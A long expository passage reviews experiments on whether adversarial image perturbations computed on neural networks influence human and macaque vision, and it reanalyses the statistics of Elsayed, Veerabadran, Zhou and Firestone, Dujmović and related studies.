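| Pair | People tested | Less accurate on adv than on image | Less accurate on adv than on flip |
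|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The last column matters most because it compares two kinds of perturbed picture. Averaging over all trials, Elsayed and colleagues found a difference with p < 0.001 for cats and dogs and for the vegetables, and p = 0.05 for spiders and snakes.

Counting people gives a more cautious answer. If adversarial and flipped perturbations were equally harmful, about half the people would do worse on the adversarial ones by chance. At least 22 of 35 would do so about 9% of the time, at least 16 of 24 about 8% of the time, and at least 23 of 32 about 1% of the time. So only the vegetables are convincing by themselves. But all three counts lean the same way, and together they come to 61 of 91. If those were 91 different people, chance would produce such a lopsided result only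 about once in 1,000 tries. (They were 38 people, most of whom did more than one pair, so the true odds are less extreme.)

Spiders and snakes showed the strongest effect in the false condition but the least significant difference between adversarial and flipped pictures. This mismatch may only be because fewer people were tested on that pair.

Experiment 1 of Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) is the best source for the size of the effect. It is the same experiment as in the 2018 paper, not a replication. The numbers of participants are identical, and Veerabadran and colleagues state that the 2018 paper first presented it. They estimate that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher for adversarial pictures than for flipped ones (95% confidence interval). They also report a Cohen's d of 0.66, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention,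 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

Suppose a person mistakes 20 of 100 flipped pictures. With adversarial pictures, the same person would typically make 24 to 29 mistakes.

### Pushing people towards a label or hiding the object

Some of these extra mistakes may occur because the perturbation hides the cat, not because it adds anything dog-like, and the flip condition doesn't fully rule this out. Altering the ears and whiskers helps lower a program's probability of "cat", and an adversarial perturbation makes those changes in the right places. When the team turned the perturbation upside down, the same changes might have landed on the carpet instead.

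Elsayed and colleagues describe changes of both kinds, based on informal inspection of the images rather than a controlled test of how the perturbations work. Some perturbations broke up the edges of the original object, which would tend to hide it. Others strengthened edges, created new boundaries between textures, or changed a texture, which could suggest a different object. Many also used dark areas, where the same change is easier to see.

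Veerabadran and colleagues concede that hidden detail may explain part of the effect. To test this, they had fifty people online sort the cat and dog pictures without the time limit. The participants made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of the flipped ones.

The difference of 4.6 points is within the range found with brief exposure. Its Cohen's d of 0.45 may not be directly comparable with the brief experiment's 0.66, because the two values seem to come from different formulas. The 0.45 equals the test statistic *t* divided by the square root of the number of people, 3.19/√50. The same calculation for the brief experiment, with its 91 combinations of person and pair, gives 4.46/√91, or about 0.47. By this measure, unlimited time barely reduced the effect.

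This result doesn't fit well with the simplest account of the 2018 experiment, in which only hurried people make these mistakes. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), for example, cites Elsayed and colleagues as finding that the perturbations generally do no harm when people have sufficient time. But they did some harm to the 50 people tested online without a time limit. If all of that harm came from hidden detail, and hidden detail matters at least as much to people in a hurry, then a push towards the target label would account for at most about 4 of the 4 to 9 points, and possibly none. This is a rough estimate, since the untimed test covered only cats and dogs and used different people. Alternatively, the perturbations may push people towards the target label even when they aren't hurried.

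The false condition is better evidence for such a push, because hiding an airplane doesn't make it look like a dog. But it shows only that the push can influence a choice between two wrong answers. A person who has no good reason to press either button may follow a very faint hint, and the perturbations in that condition were also a quarter larger. When the picture shows a cat, the hint has to compete with the cat's visible features. No single condition therefore shows that a push towards "dog" makes people mistake a cat for a dog, though the two results together make it plausible. Veerabadran and colleagues later used smaller perturbations and pairs of pictures perturbed towards different labels, partly to settle this.

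### How alike the failures are

Elsayed and colleagues conclude that their findings "show remarkable similarities between failure cases of CNNs [convolutional networks] and human vision." This is a stronger claim than that the images affected people, and the evidence for it is weaker.

Replacing flipped perturbations with adversarial ones lowered the test networks' accuracy by 72 to 89 points, but people's by only 4 to 9. Elsayed concluded in slides that even time-limited people are "much more robust than ML models". A later study, *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), gave people 200 milliseconds and nine possible answers, and also found them only very weakly sensitive to small perturbations computed for ordinary networks.

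The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, however, because both test networks had the same design as a classifier that the program had attacked. The perturbations only had to transfer to a similar network, whereas to affect a person they had to transfer to a very different system. A perturbation computed directly for a human brain might work much better, so the few extra points are a lower limit on how easily people can be fooled. A test on a network with a quite different design would have better shown how far these perturbations transfer.

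If people and classifiers fail in similar cases, they should also fail on the same pictures, but the experiment could hardly test that. Because of the filter, the ten classifiers failed on every adversarial picture, including those that people got right, so error consistency between people and any of these classifiers is 0 on those pictures, whatever people answer.

Mixing adversarial and flipped pictures in equal parts gives a more meaningful number. Suppose a network fails on all the adversarial pictures and none of the flipped ones, while people fail on 26% of the adversarial pictures and 20% of the flipped ones. The people and the network are both wrong on 26% of the adversarial pictures and both right on 80% of the flipped ones, so they match on 53% overall. Chance would give 50%, because the network is right half the time. Error consistency is the excess over chance divided by the largest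 possible excess, so here it is 3/50 = 0.06. In this set-up, it always equals the difference between people's two error rates, so the measured effect corresponds to 0.04 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 means identical errors. A better design would include pictures that fooled only some of the classifiers and check whether those also fooled fewer people.

Elsayed and colleagues also found that, in the false condition, people answered fastest for spiders and snakes, where the bias towards the target was strongest, and slowest for the vegetables, where it was weakest. The correlation between response time and bias was close to perfect (−1, p < 0.01). The team takes this to mean that people were more confident when a perturbation worked better. But the correlation is based on only three points, one for each pair. Three pairs would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, and people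 may simply decide faster about spiders and snakes than about vegetables.

The answers within the pairs give somewhat better evidence. When the team split them into fast, medium and slow thirds, the bias was significant among the fast answers but not among the slow ones. The team took speed as a sign of confidence, but people who answer quickly may instead have had less time to correct a first impression. In the adv condition, by contrast, people took longer over adversarial pictures than over the others, although only two of the comparisons were significant. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the added dog-like features conflict with the real cat there and make people hesitate. That is reasonable, but it means that they read both fast and slow answers as signs that the perturbation was working.

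The results for individual pictures in the paper are more dramatic than the averages. Four of six people who briefly saw one adversarial picture of a spider called it a snake, as did one of four who saw the unperturbed photograph. With so few viewers per picture, some results like this will occur by chance. If people make errors on 30% of brief pictures, at least four of six will be wrong on about 7% of pictures, or 14 in a set of 200. Chance is a less likely explanation for the result with one photograph of a dog. All seven people who saw the adversarial version called it a cat, compared with two of seven for the original and one of six for the flipped version.

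The team used the spider to show that the effect fades when people have more time to look. After the experiment, they emailed the picture to 13 participants in a survey, and none called it a snake. The survey is a useful check on that picture, but it gives no rate for the whole set, and the team couldn't control how long people looked or on what screen. The earlier version of the paper opens with an exception, a photograph of a cat that still looks like a dog after a long look. The cat's white whiskers and the original outline of its head are still visible to anyone who looks for them. Elsayed and colleagues leave open whether the picture now shows a dog or still shows a cat but fools people.

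## What the time limit contributes, and what happens without it

Elsayed and colleagues mention three possible reasons why their short exposures brought out an effect:

- Feedback protects people, and a brief picture followed by a mask leaves too little time for it to work.
- The influence is weak at any exposure, and it shows only when a brief look leaves people unsure of what they saw.
- The perturbations are the wrong ones. People with unlimited time may be just as easy to fool, but not with perturbations computed on networks that have no feedback.

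If feedback in the brain protects people from adversarial images when they have more time, adding feedback to networks might make them harder to fool, and Elsayed and colleagues recommend looking into this. But their experiment gives no reason to expect that benefit if the images still influence people and the effect is merely hard to measure.

The signal detection model behind d′ shows how the second explanation would work. Suppose the evidence for "cat" in a photograph of a cat varies from one look to the next with a standard deviation of 1, and a person answers "dog" whenever the evidence falls below zero. In a brief look the evidence averages 0.84, so the person is wrong 20% of the time. A perturbation that lowers the average by 0.2 raises the error rate to 26%. In a long look the evidence averages 3, and the same perturbation raises the error rate from 0.13% to 0.26%. An experimenter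 would need about 750 trials with the perturbation and 750 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the first difference, and more than 20,000 of each to have the same chance of detecting the second.

### Two versions of the same picture

Veerabadran and colleagues measured a weak influence without a time limit. They showed people two perturbed versions of one photograph side by side and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. Both versions showed the same object, so people couldn't choose based on the object alone. The pictures stayed on the screen until the person chose.

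| Experiment | People | First picture | Second picture | Choices of the predicted picture, above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | A cat, perturbed to look more like a cat to networks | The same cat, perturbed to look less like one | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | 396 | Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | The same photograph with that perturbation flipped left to right | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | 389 | Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | The same photograph, perturbed towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

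(The last column gives 95% confidence intervals. Each experiment had four versions with different targets, such as dogs, birds and bottles, and about 100 people did each version.)

The team used six classifiers to compute the perturbations, with an ε of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Because people took part online, on screens of different sizes and at different distances, the program randomly rotated, shrank and shifted the picture while computing each perturbation. This favours perturbations that still affect networks when the view changes.

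The bias was reliable for every target and grew with ε. It was still detectable at an ε of 2, where people in Experiment 4 chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A network that the program hadn't attacked chose it 85.3% of the time. For a choice between two pictures, the sensitivity measure d′ is √2 × z(proportion of predicted choices). It was about 0.07 for people and 1.5 for the network, so by this measure the network was about 20 times as sensitive to the perturbations.

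Each experiment has a weakness that another one covers. In Experiment 2, a perturbation might make a cat more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. Experiment 3 compares perturbations of equal strength, but the unflipped ones distorted the photographs more noticeably, and people might have chosen the more distorted picture, though the team concluded from a control experiment that they hadn't. Experiment 4 deals with both problems by asking two questions about the same pair, such as "which is more cat-like?" and "which is more truck-like?", in alternating blocks. Somebody who always chose the sharper or the more distorted picture would give the same answer to both questions and so score exactly 50%. However, the questions are strange. Veerabadran and colleagues give the example of asking which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

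The researchers also told people that their answers would be compared with a machine's. This may have encouraged some to guess what a machine would choose, although they were asked to use their own judgment.

### More cat-like is not the same as a cat

A person who says that the omelette on the left looks more like a cat still knows that it is an omelette, just as someone can say which of two grey cars is bluer without thinking that either is blue. The person is only ranking the omelettes by their likeness to a cat, so neither choice is a mistake, whereas a classifier that labels a dog as a cat is wrong.

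The same people could therefore show a bias in all of these experiments and never misidentify a picture. Veerabadran and colleagues checked this by asking people to classify single adversarial images, and they made relatively few errors even at an ε of 16. Experiments 2 to 4 are good evidence that perturbations influence careful viewers, but they don't show that perturbations make those viewers misidentify images.

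The signal detection model puts the paired and single pictures on one scale, by calculating how large a push would produce each result.

| Task | Viewing time | ε | Result | Push, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify one picture | about 65 ms | 32 | errors 4 to 9 points higher than with flipped perturbations | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Classify one picture (cats and dogs) | unlimited | 32 | 13.5% errors, against 8.9% with flipped perturbations | 0.24 |
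| Choose between two pictures (Experiment 3) | unlimited | 2 to 16 | 55% to 57% predicted choices | about 0.2 |

The first row assumes that people misclassify between 20% and 35% of briefly shown pictures with flipped perturbations. The calculation is rough because it treats all people and pictures alike, and because a standard deviation may not mean the same thing for brief and long viewing. In the first two rows, part of the push may also come from perturbations that hide the object. Still, the push is not much smaller with unlimited time, which suggests that feedback doesn't remove most of the perturbations' influence.

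This favours the second explanation. It also rules out the strongest form of the other two, because perturbations computed on networks without feedback influenced people who had unlimited time. Feedback might still weaken the influence. To test this, an experimenter could show the same pairs for different lengths of time, with and without a mask. They could also blur single photographs until people with unlimited time made as many errors as people who saw sharp ones for 65 milliseconds. If perturbations then added equally many errors in both groups, the time limit would matter only because it makes the task hard.

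People can also be unsure about a sharp picture when they have no time pressure. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), Wei, Zhang and colleagues generated handwritten digits that lie on a network's boundary between two labels, such as 3 and 7, or that two networks label differently. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people, who could choose any digit from 0 to 9. For roughly 80% of the images, at least four in five answers were one of the two intended digits, and people disagreed about more than half of the images. Images near a network's boundary are thus often near people's boundaries too, where a small change to the image can change the answer. These disagreements are not errors, however, because the images have no clearly correct label.

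### Shape, texture and the choice of network

Veerabadran and colleagues then asked which kind of network's perturbations influence people most. They compared convolutional networks with self-attention networks, which cut a picture into patches and combine information from all of them at every step. Convolutional networks start from small neighbourhoods and combine distant parts of the picture only in later layers. Both kinds were trained on the same photographs and were about equally accurate on ImageNet (86.3% and 86.6%).

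When the team repeated Experiment 4 with perturbations from each kind of network separately, people chose the predicted picture 51.5% of the time for convolutional networks and 52.5% for self-attention networks. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.062). In Experiment 5, a more sensitive test, 396 people saw the two kinds of perturbation side by side, with the same photograph, the same target and an ε of 16, and chose which picture looked more like the target. They chose the one from the self-attention networks about 60% of the time.

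The team explains people's preference by suggesting that self-attention networks rely more on shape, as people do. These networks' perturbations contained more edges, often along the outlines of objects in the photograph. People also tended to prefer the picture whose perturbation had stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16. In a test on pictures with artificial textures, the self-attention networks had a higher shape bias (46.9% against 41.7%). The difference is small, and the two kinds of network differ in many other ways, so shape bias may not explain people's preference.

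The test itself comes from a disputed line of work. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and others tested people and networks on pictures like the cat with elephant skin, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. People mostly named the shape and convolutional networks the texture, and many researchers concluded that such networks are biased towards texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to how the experiment set the two cues against each other:

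- The "texture" often included colours and bits of outline from the second object.
- It covered the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more of it to go on.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories and measured how much accuracy remained. To remove texture, they smoothed the surfaces but kept the edges. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares. They used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a mask.

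The classifier ResNet-50, trained in the basic way, kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without overall shape, but only 28% without local shape. People kept 76% without local shape. These networks therefore seem to depend more on small pieces of outline than on texture, although shuffling 36 squares of the image to remove local shape also creates many false edges, which may account for some of the drop. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% without local shape, so much of the gap between people and networks comes from training rather than the convolutional design.

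If Burgert and colleagues are right, networks could share features with people without recognizing whole shapes. A perturbation that adds a few ear-like edges might influence both. This fits the finding that people prefer perturbations with stronger edges, but nobody has directly tested whether local shape causes the influence.

### Perturbations that change what people report

A bias of a few points between near-identical pictures doesn't establish that such small changes can make an unhurried person name the wrong object. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) tried to make human faces look like monkey faces and vice versa. They showed each picture for 1.5 seconds and gave people unlimited time to answer. Perturbations computed on 14 standard classifiers had essentially no effect on people, even when the changes were easy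 to see.

Other methods worked better on the same task, turning human faces into monkey faces. The most effective were a network that had learned to translate one kind of face into the other and a classifier that the team had adjusted to predict the responses of 22 face-selective neurons in a macaque. Perturbations from a better model of the visual system can evidently have effects that those from an ordinary classifier can't.

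In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo computed perturbations on four versions of ResNet-50, one standard and three made robust by including perturbed images in their training. They showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds without a mask, then gave them unlimited time to choose among nine animals, such as dog, frog and crab.

This team limited the total distance between the original and the perturbed picture (the square root of the summed squared changes, with values from 0 to 1) instead of the change to each value. Their main limit was 30. Spread over a picture's 150,528 colour values, that is a typical change of at most

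30 / √150,528 × 255 ≈ 20 levels

Random noise of this strength hardly affects people, and two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130 on the same scale.

When the program perturbed photographs to make the best robust network misclassify them, people also misidentified the animal about 90% of the time. When it perturbed them to make the network choose a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations made with the standard network had almost no effect on people. People began to choose the target more than 10% of the time at a perturbation limit of only 9, or about 6 levels. Still, it typically took about twice as strong a perturbation to disrupt people's answers as much as those of a second robust network.

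| Networks attacked | Typical change, in levels | How people saw the pictures | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten standard classifiers | up to 32 | one at a time, about 65 ms, then a mask | 4 to 9 points more errors than with flipped perturbations |
| Six standard classifiers | up to 16 | in pairs, unlimited time | predicted choice 3 to 7 points above chance |
| 14 standard classifiers | up to 28 | one at a time, 1.5 seconds | essentially none |
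| One standard classifier | up to 20 | one at a time, 200 ms | almost none |
| One robust classifier | up to 20 | one at a time, 200 ms | 60% chose the target (chance 11%) |

The third and fourth rows are consistent with the second. With a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, people make the predicted choice 55% or 56% of the time in a paired comparison, but the same shift barely changes their answers when they can already see clearly what is in the picture.

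The result in the last row can't come from the same kind of weak influence. The program may have drawn the target animal, like the dog on the grey wall, in which case people who answered "bird" were not fooled. Because the limit applies to the total change, the program can concentrate its changes in one area. It could change every value in a square 44 pixels wide by 100 levels and leave the rest of the 224-pixel picture alone, which is enough for an eye or a beak. But drawing well within this limit is hard. When the team blended in photographs of the target animal at the same strength, people didn't choose that animal more often than usual.

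These results count against the idea that feedback protects people from adversarial perturbations in general. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo also varied the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds, which made little difference. But they used no mask, so the brain could keep processing even the briefest picture after it disappeared. So the follow-up shows that the perturbations work when feedback is available, but it did not test what happens without it.

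The third explanation turns out to be half right. Standard networks do produce the wrong perturbations for people, and better ones have a large effect. But the missing feedback can't be the reason, because the robust networks have no feedback either. They have the same design as the standard one and differ only in training. (Even so, a robust network doesn't necessarily sort pictures into categories as people do, as *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues.)

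### Perturbations aimed at neurons

If feedback does protect people, the first wave of activity in the visual cortex should be easy to disturb, and later processing should correct the disturbance. Recordings from monkeys support the first prediction. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) attacked sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the main pathway for recognizing objects. Because slopes can't be calculated through a brain, they fitted a robust network to the responses of 21 sites and used it to compute perturbations. They then showed the perturbed images to the monkey and refitted the network to the new responses, repeating the process over six days.

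The team measured each site's sensitivity as the largest change in response that a perturbation caused, divided by the site's normal variation across photographs. By this measure, the sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard network but slightly more sensitive than units in robust ones. Their true sensitivity could only be higher, since the fitted network was an imperfect model of the neurons.

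The sites averaged 216 spikes per second for their favourite categories. Perturbations with a typical size of about 7 levels drove their responses to pictures from their least favourite categories up to 310 spikes per second. The altered pictures usually didn't look like the favourite category, so a strong response at a site doesn't mean that an animal sees the corresponding object.

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues went further by trying to change the activity of chosen sites while leaving their neighbours alone. In three macaques, they recorded from about ten sites at a time, fitted a robust network overnight and showed the perturbed pictures the next day. Activity moved in the intended direction by an average of 2.7 standard deviations of its normal range, about two and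 a half times as far as in unintended directions. The effects were smaller and less precise than the fitted network had predicted. The method worked about equally well when the team showed pieces of a scene for 180 milliseconds each to imitate natural eye movements.

The perturbations looked nearly imperceptible to the researchers, who suggest that many different patterns of activity in this part of the brain may correspond to much the same perception. But they didn't test what the monkeys perceived, so we can't tell from the recordings whether the added activity changed anything the animals could have reported.

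Both teams counted spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared. That window includes the first pass and perhaps some early feedback, but it ends well before 320 milliseconds, when a helpful scene begins to improve the brain's response to a degraded object. The recordings are therefore compatible with the first explanation, that the early response changes and later processing could correct it. They are equally compatible with later areas averaging over millions of neurons, most of which the perturbation didn't target. Recording for longer, while the monkey reports what it sees, would help to separate these possibilities.

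The evidence from human brains is less direct. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used existing brain scans of four people who had viewed 1,000 photographs. They fitted 14 standard networks and several robust ones to predict activity in the areas that respond most to faces, bodies or places. The standard networks predicted the scans about equally well, but perturbations typically about 3 levels in size greatly changed their predictions. A perturbation computed for one standard network had little effect on the others.

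Perturbations from robust networks transferred better, especially to other robust networks. They also made sense to a human viewer. Those meant to raise the face area's response made pictures more face-like, and some of those meant to raise the place area's response turned people into background. This may be why such perturbations affect people's answers so strongly. But the team didn't scan anyone's brain while they looked at the perturbed pictures, so the effects on these brain areas are only predictions. The results also don't directly show what a time limit does.

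McNeal and Ratan Murty consider the standard networks unlike the brain partly because they assume that a change people can't see shouldn't alter a brain area's response. The macaque recordings make that assumption doubtful for single sites, which responded to changes of less than one level on average. It may hold better for brain scans, where each measurement pools a very large number of neurons. Robust networks also don't match the brain in every respect. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared recordings from two macaques, trial by trial, with standard networks, robust networks and networks trained on much larger collections of photographs. It found that the networks' decision signals diverged from the monkeys'.

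## Whether people can tell what a network sees in an adversarial image

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested how well people can guess the labels that networks give to adversarial images. Most people did better than chance, but other researchers soon disputed how far they and the networks agreed. A person can guess correctly without being fooled by the image. Someone certain that a round golden blob isn't a bagel can still guess that a network labels it "bagel", because they can see something it has in common with bagels. A hurried viewer who calls a perturbed cat a dog, by contrast, may be fooled.

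### Eight experiments on guessing a network's label

In all but one of the experiments, Zhou and Firestone told people online about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, then asked them to guess its answers. Four experiments used the same 48 fooling images (synthetic patterns that a network confidently labels). The others used:

- eight pictures resembling television static
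- 100 handwritten digits, with some pixels changed so that a network misread them
- 22 photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner
- 106 computer-rendered objects, in three views each, such as an orange whose texture made a network label it "power drill"

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people agreed with the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the data Zhou and Firestone had made public to calculate the average share of pictures on which a person and the network agreed.

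| Pictures | Choice | People counted as above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images | network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images | 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
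| Static | which of eight pictures fits a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Digits | which other digit the machine saw | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch | network's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects | network's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement hardly changed when people were asked "What is this?" instead of being asked to guess what a machine would say. Zhou and Firestone conclude that people's success doesn't depend on being asked to think like a machine. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post that reanalyses the data, points out that people may have been naming what each picture looked like in both versions. If so, the experiments are weak evidence about whether people understand networks. The answers to "What is this?" don't show that people were fooled either, because they had to pick one of the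 48 labels even if none seemed right. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people truly recognized most of the images.

Other tasks give even weaker evidence that people are fooled. In the digit task, people knew that the obvious answer was unavailable, and someone who guesses that the machine classified an altered 4 as a 7 still sees a 4. According to the blog post, people also answered "8" very often, regardless of the machine's answer. In the photographs, some patches looked like tiny versions of the object the network named, so a person who sees a milk can in the corner of a picture of a train may be describing the picture correctly.

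### How blind guessing produces 45% "agreement"

The two ways of counting differ most in the experiments with 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone counted 88% of people in them as above chance, although the average person agreed with the network on only about five of the 48 images.

Someone who picks labels blindly has a 1 in 48 chance of matching the network on each image, so the expected number of matches is one. The researchers counted everybody with two or more matches as above chance. Exactly one match is neither above nor below chance, so they counted half of the people with one. The probability of exactly *k* matches is

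P(*k*) = C(48, *k*) × (1/48)^*k* × (47/48)^(48 − *k*)

where C(48, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 48. This gives:

| Matches | Probability when guessing | Share counted | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4% | none | 0% |
| 1 | 37.2% | half | 18.6% |
| 2 or more | 26.4% | all | 26.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 45.0% |

If the participants had guessed at random, the method would have counted about 45% of them as agreeing with the network. It actually counted 142 of 161 (88%), far more than guessing could plausibly produce.

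But the 88% figure is a poor measure of how much those people agreed with the network. If everyone had a 1 in 16 chance of matching the network on each image, they would average three matches, and the method would still count about 88% of them as agreeing. Agreement on every image would raise the figure by only 12 points, to 100%. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the network on as many as half of the images.

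Firestone was one of the paper's reviewers, so he could answer this criticism before it appeared. The journal *eLife* published the reviews with the replies of Dujmović and colleagues. Firestone compares the count to a test of a diet described as totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose weight, that description is wrong, even if most of them lose only a pound. The average weight change could mislead, because a few people might lose a great deal while most gain a little. He adds that the result is more impressive against a baseline of 45% than against the 50% many readers would assume.

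Both points are right and consistent with the criticism. The count tests whether most people agree with the network more than blind guessers would, and the average measures how much they agree. Someone deciding whether to go on the diet would want to know the average.

Counting the people who individually do significantly better than chance doesn't measure the degree of agreement either, because the result depends heavily on the number of trials. By this method, the blog post finds only 8.4% of people above chance for the static pictures, compared with the 81% Zhou and Firestone reported. But each person had just eight trials, and the post counted people as above chance only if they got at least five matches. If everyone had a 29% chance of a match on each trial, only about 5% would get that many.

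### A few clear matches and many vague ones

Agreement between people and the network also varied widely from image to image. With 48 labels, the network's label was people's most popular choice for a quarter of the images and among their five most popular for 63%, compared with about 2% and 10% expected from guessing. Its average rank was only ninth, so it must have ranked around 20th on average for the remaining 37% of images, not far from the 24.5 expected from guessing.

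In their appendix, Dujmović and colleagues break down the answers to "What is this?" by image. A majority of people chose the network's label for only one image, a "chain-link fence" that does look like one. For most of the others, people spread their answers over many labels. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement wasn't significantly above chance.

Whether the fence should count depends on what researchers are testing. Dujmović and colleagues say that such a picture can hardly be called adversarial, since it shows the object in the network's label. Firestone was looking for exactly this kind of evidence, a supposedly unrecognizable image that people recognize. But if researchers remove every image on which people agree with the network, the remaining images can't show agreement. Definitions of adversarial images that exclude people from the start have the same problem.

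### Wrong labels that also fit the picture

When people choose between "bagel" and a random label such as "chain-link fence", they can get the right answer just by ruling out the fence. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the fooling images and 200 people, who each chose from four labels, one of them the network's. For half of the people, the other three labels were random picks from the original 48. For the rest, the team picked wrong labels that shared visible features with the image. For example, the network labelled an image containing a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

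People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% of the time when they were similar, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The network had chosen that label with more than 99% confidence, even though its 1,000 labels included all of these alternatives.

Ruling out labels could account for most of the numbers so far. Suppose that for half of the images, a person can narrow the 48 labels down to five, always including the network's, and for the other half can't rule out any. The person then picks at random from the labels that remain.

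| Task | Invented observer | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels, one random | 73% | 74% |
| 48 labels | 11% | 10% |
| Four labels, three random | 56% | 50% |
| Four labels that all fit | 25% | 28.5% |

This observer never identifies the network's label outright, but its scores are close to people's. Real people did identify a few images, such as the fence, and the ten images in the last two rows may not be typical, so the match doesn't prove that people work this way. But it does show that the same modest ability can produce scores of 74% with two labels and 10% with 48. To narrow the choices down, a person must still see something in the picture that is connected to the network's label.

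Firestone objects that the experimenters chose labels that looked right to them, so it's unsurprising that other people preferred those labels too. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge this risk and don't claim that agreement would be near chance if people could choose from all 1,000 labels. Their result supports the narrower conclusion that each of these images suggests one label to the network and several to people.

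### Different images, different agreement

If a network and people recognized tile roofs in the same way, people should recognize most of the images that the network confidently classifies as tile roofs. Dujmović and colleagues took five fooling images for each of ten categories and asked 100 people which looked most and least like the category. Another 200 people then saw either the best or the worst image from each category and chose from four labels. Their choices matched the network's label well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, although the network's confidence was equal for both. For "tile roof", agreement was 75% with the image from the previous experiment and about 17% with a different one.

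Choosing the worst of five images was bound to lower agreement, as Firestone points out, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people do on a typical image. The original 48 images may not be typical either. They were the ones that Nguyen and colleagues, who made the images, displayed in their paper, and researchers may prefer to print striking examples.

How often people agree with the network also depends on the kind of image. In a third experiment, 198 people chose from ten labels, so guessing would give 10% agreement. Agreement was about 26% for images made to fool networks trained on ImageNet. For images made to fool a network that classifies handwritten digits, it was 13.5% when the image had a regular pattern and 10.4% when it looked like noise.

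Dujmović and colleagues then made their own adversarial images that looked like static. They started with random pixels and used the network's gradient to adjust them until the network gave a chosen label more than 99% confidence. Two hundred people saw three of these images at a time, along with five photographs of a target category, and picked the image that fitted the category. They did no better than chance, and no single image scored significantly above chance.

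Firestone accepts this result and suggests that the limits of human eyesight may explain it. He and Zhou had already doubted in their paper that anyone could see a gibbon in the perturbed panda, where the changes are tiny. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main reason people and networks differ, because some attacks fool networks with changes that are easy to see, such as a different colour or pose. That is a good argument about adversarial images in general, but it doesn't rule out eyesight as the reason for this result.

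The reviewers asked whether a second network could identify the static made for the first. If it couldn't, people's failure to do so would not suggest that they differ from networks more than networks differ from one another. The team responded with a new experiment on different images. From 10,000 evolved pictures, they selected 20 that at least nine of ten networks had labelled the same way. Another 200 people then chose from four labels for each picture. Their agreement with the networks was well above chance (25%) when the alternative labels were random, but slightly below it when the alternatives were similar.

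Two of the ten networks, picked at random, gave the same label more than 90% of the time. But the team had selected pictures on which at least nine networks agreed, which guaranteed at least 80%, because nine networks form 36 of the 45 possible pairs. Other choices lowered people's agreement. The team based the alternative labels on names that 20 other people had suggested for each picture, and the first author removed pictures that really looked like the category. The experiment is good evidence that people often prefer a different label from the one the networks share, but these choices exaggerate the contrast between people and networks.

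Zhou and Firestone predict that people will see a resemblance to the network's label whenever the noise is visible, the image fools several networks, and the network under attack recognizes ordinary pictures about as well as people do. The result with random alternatives fits this prediction, which doesn't require people to prefer that label to all others.

### How strong a claim the results support

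Firestone says that he and Zhou wanted to refute the claim by Nguyen and colleagues that their fooling images were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". He reports that Nguyen later agreed the phrase may have been an overstatement. Dujmović and colleagues answer that Nguyen's team had claimed only that such images are possible, and had already noted that some make sense once you know the label.

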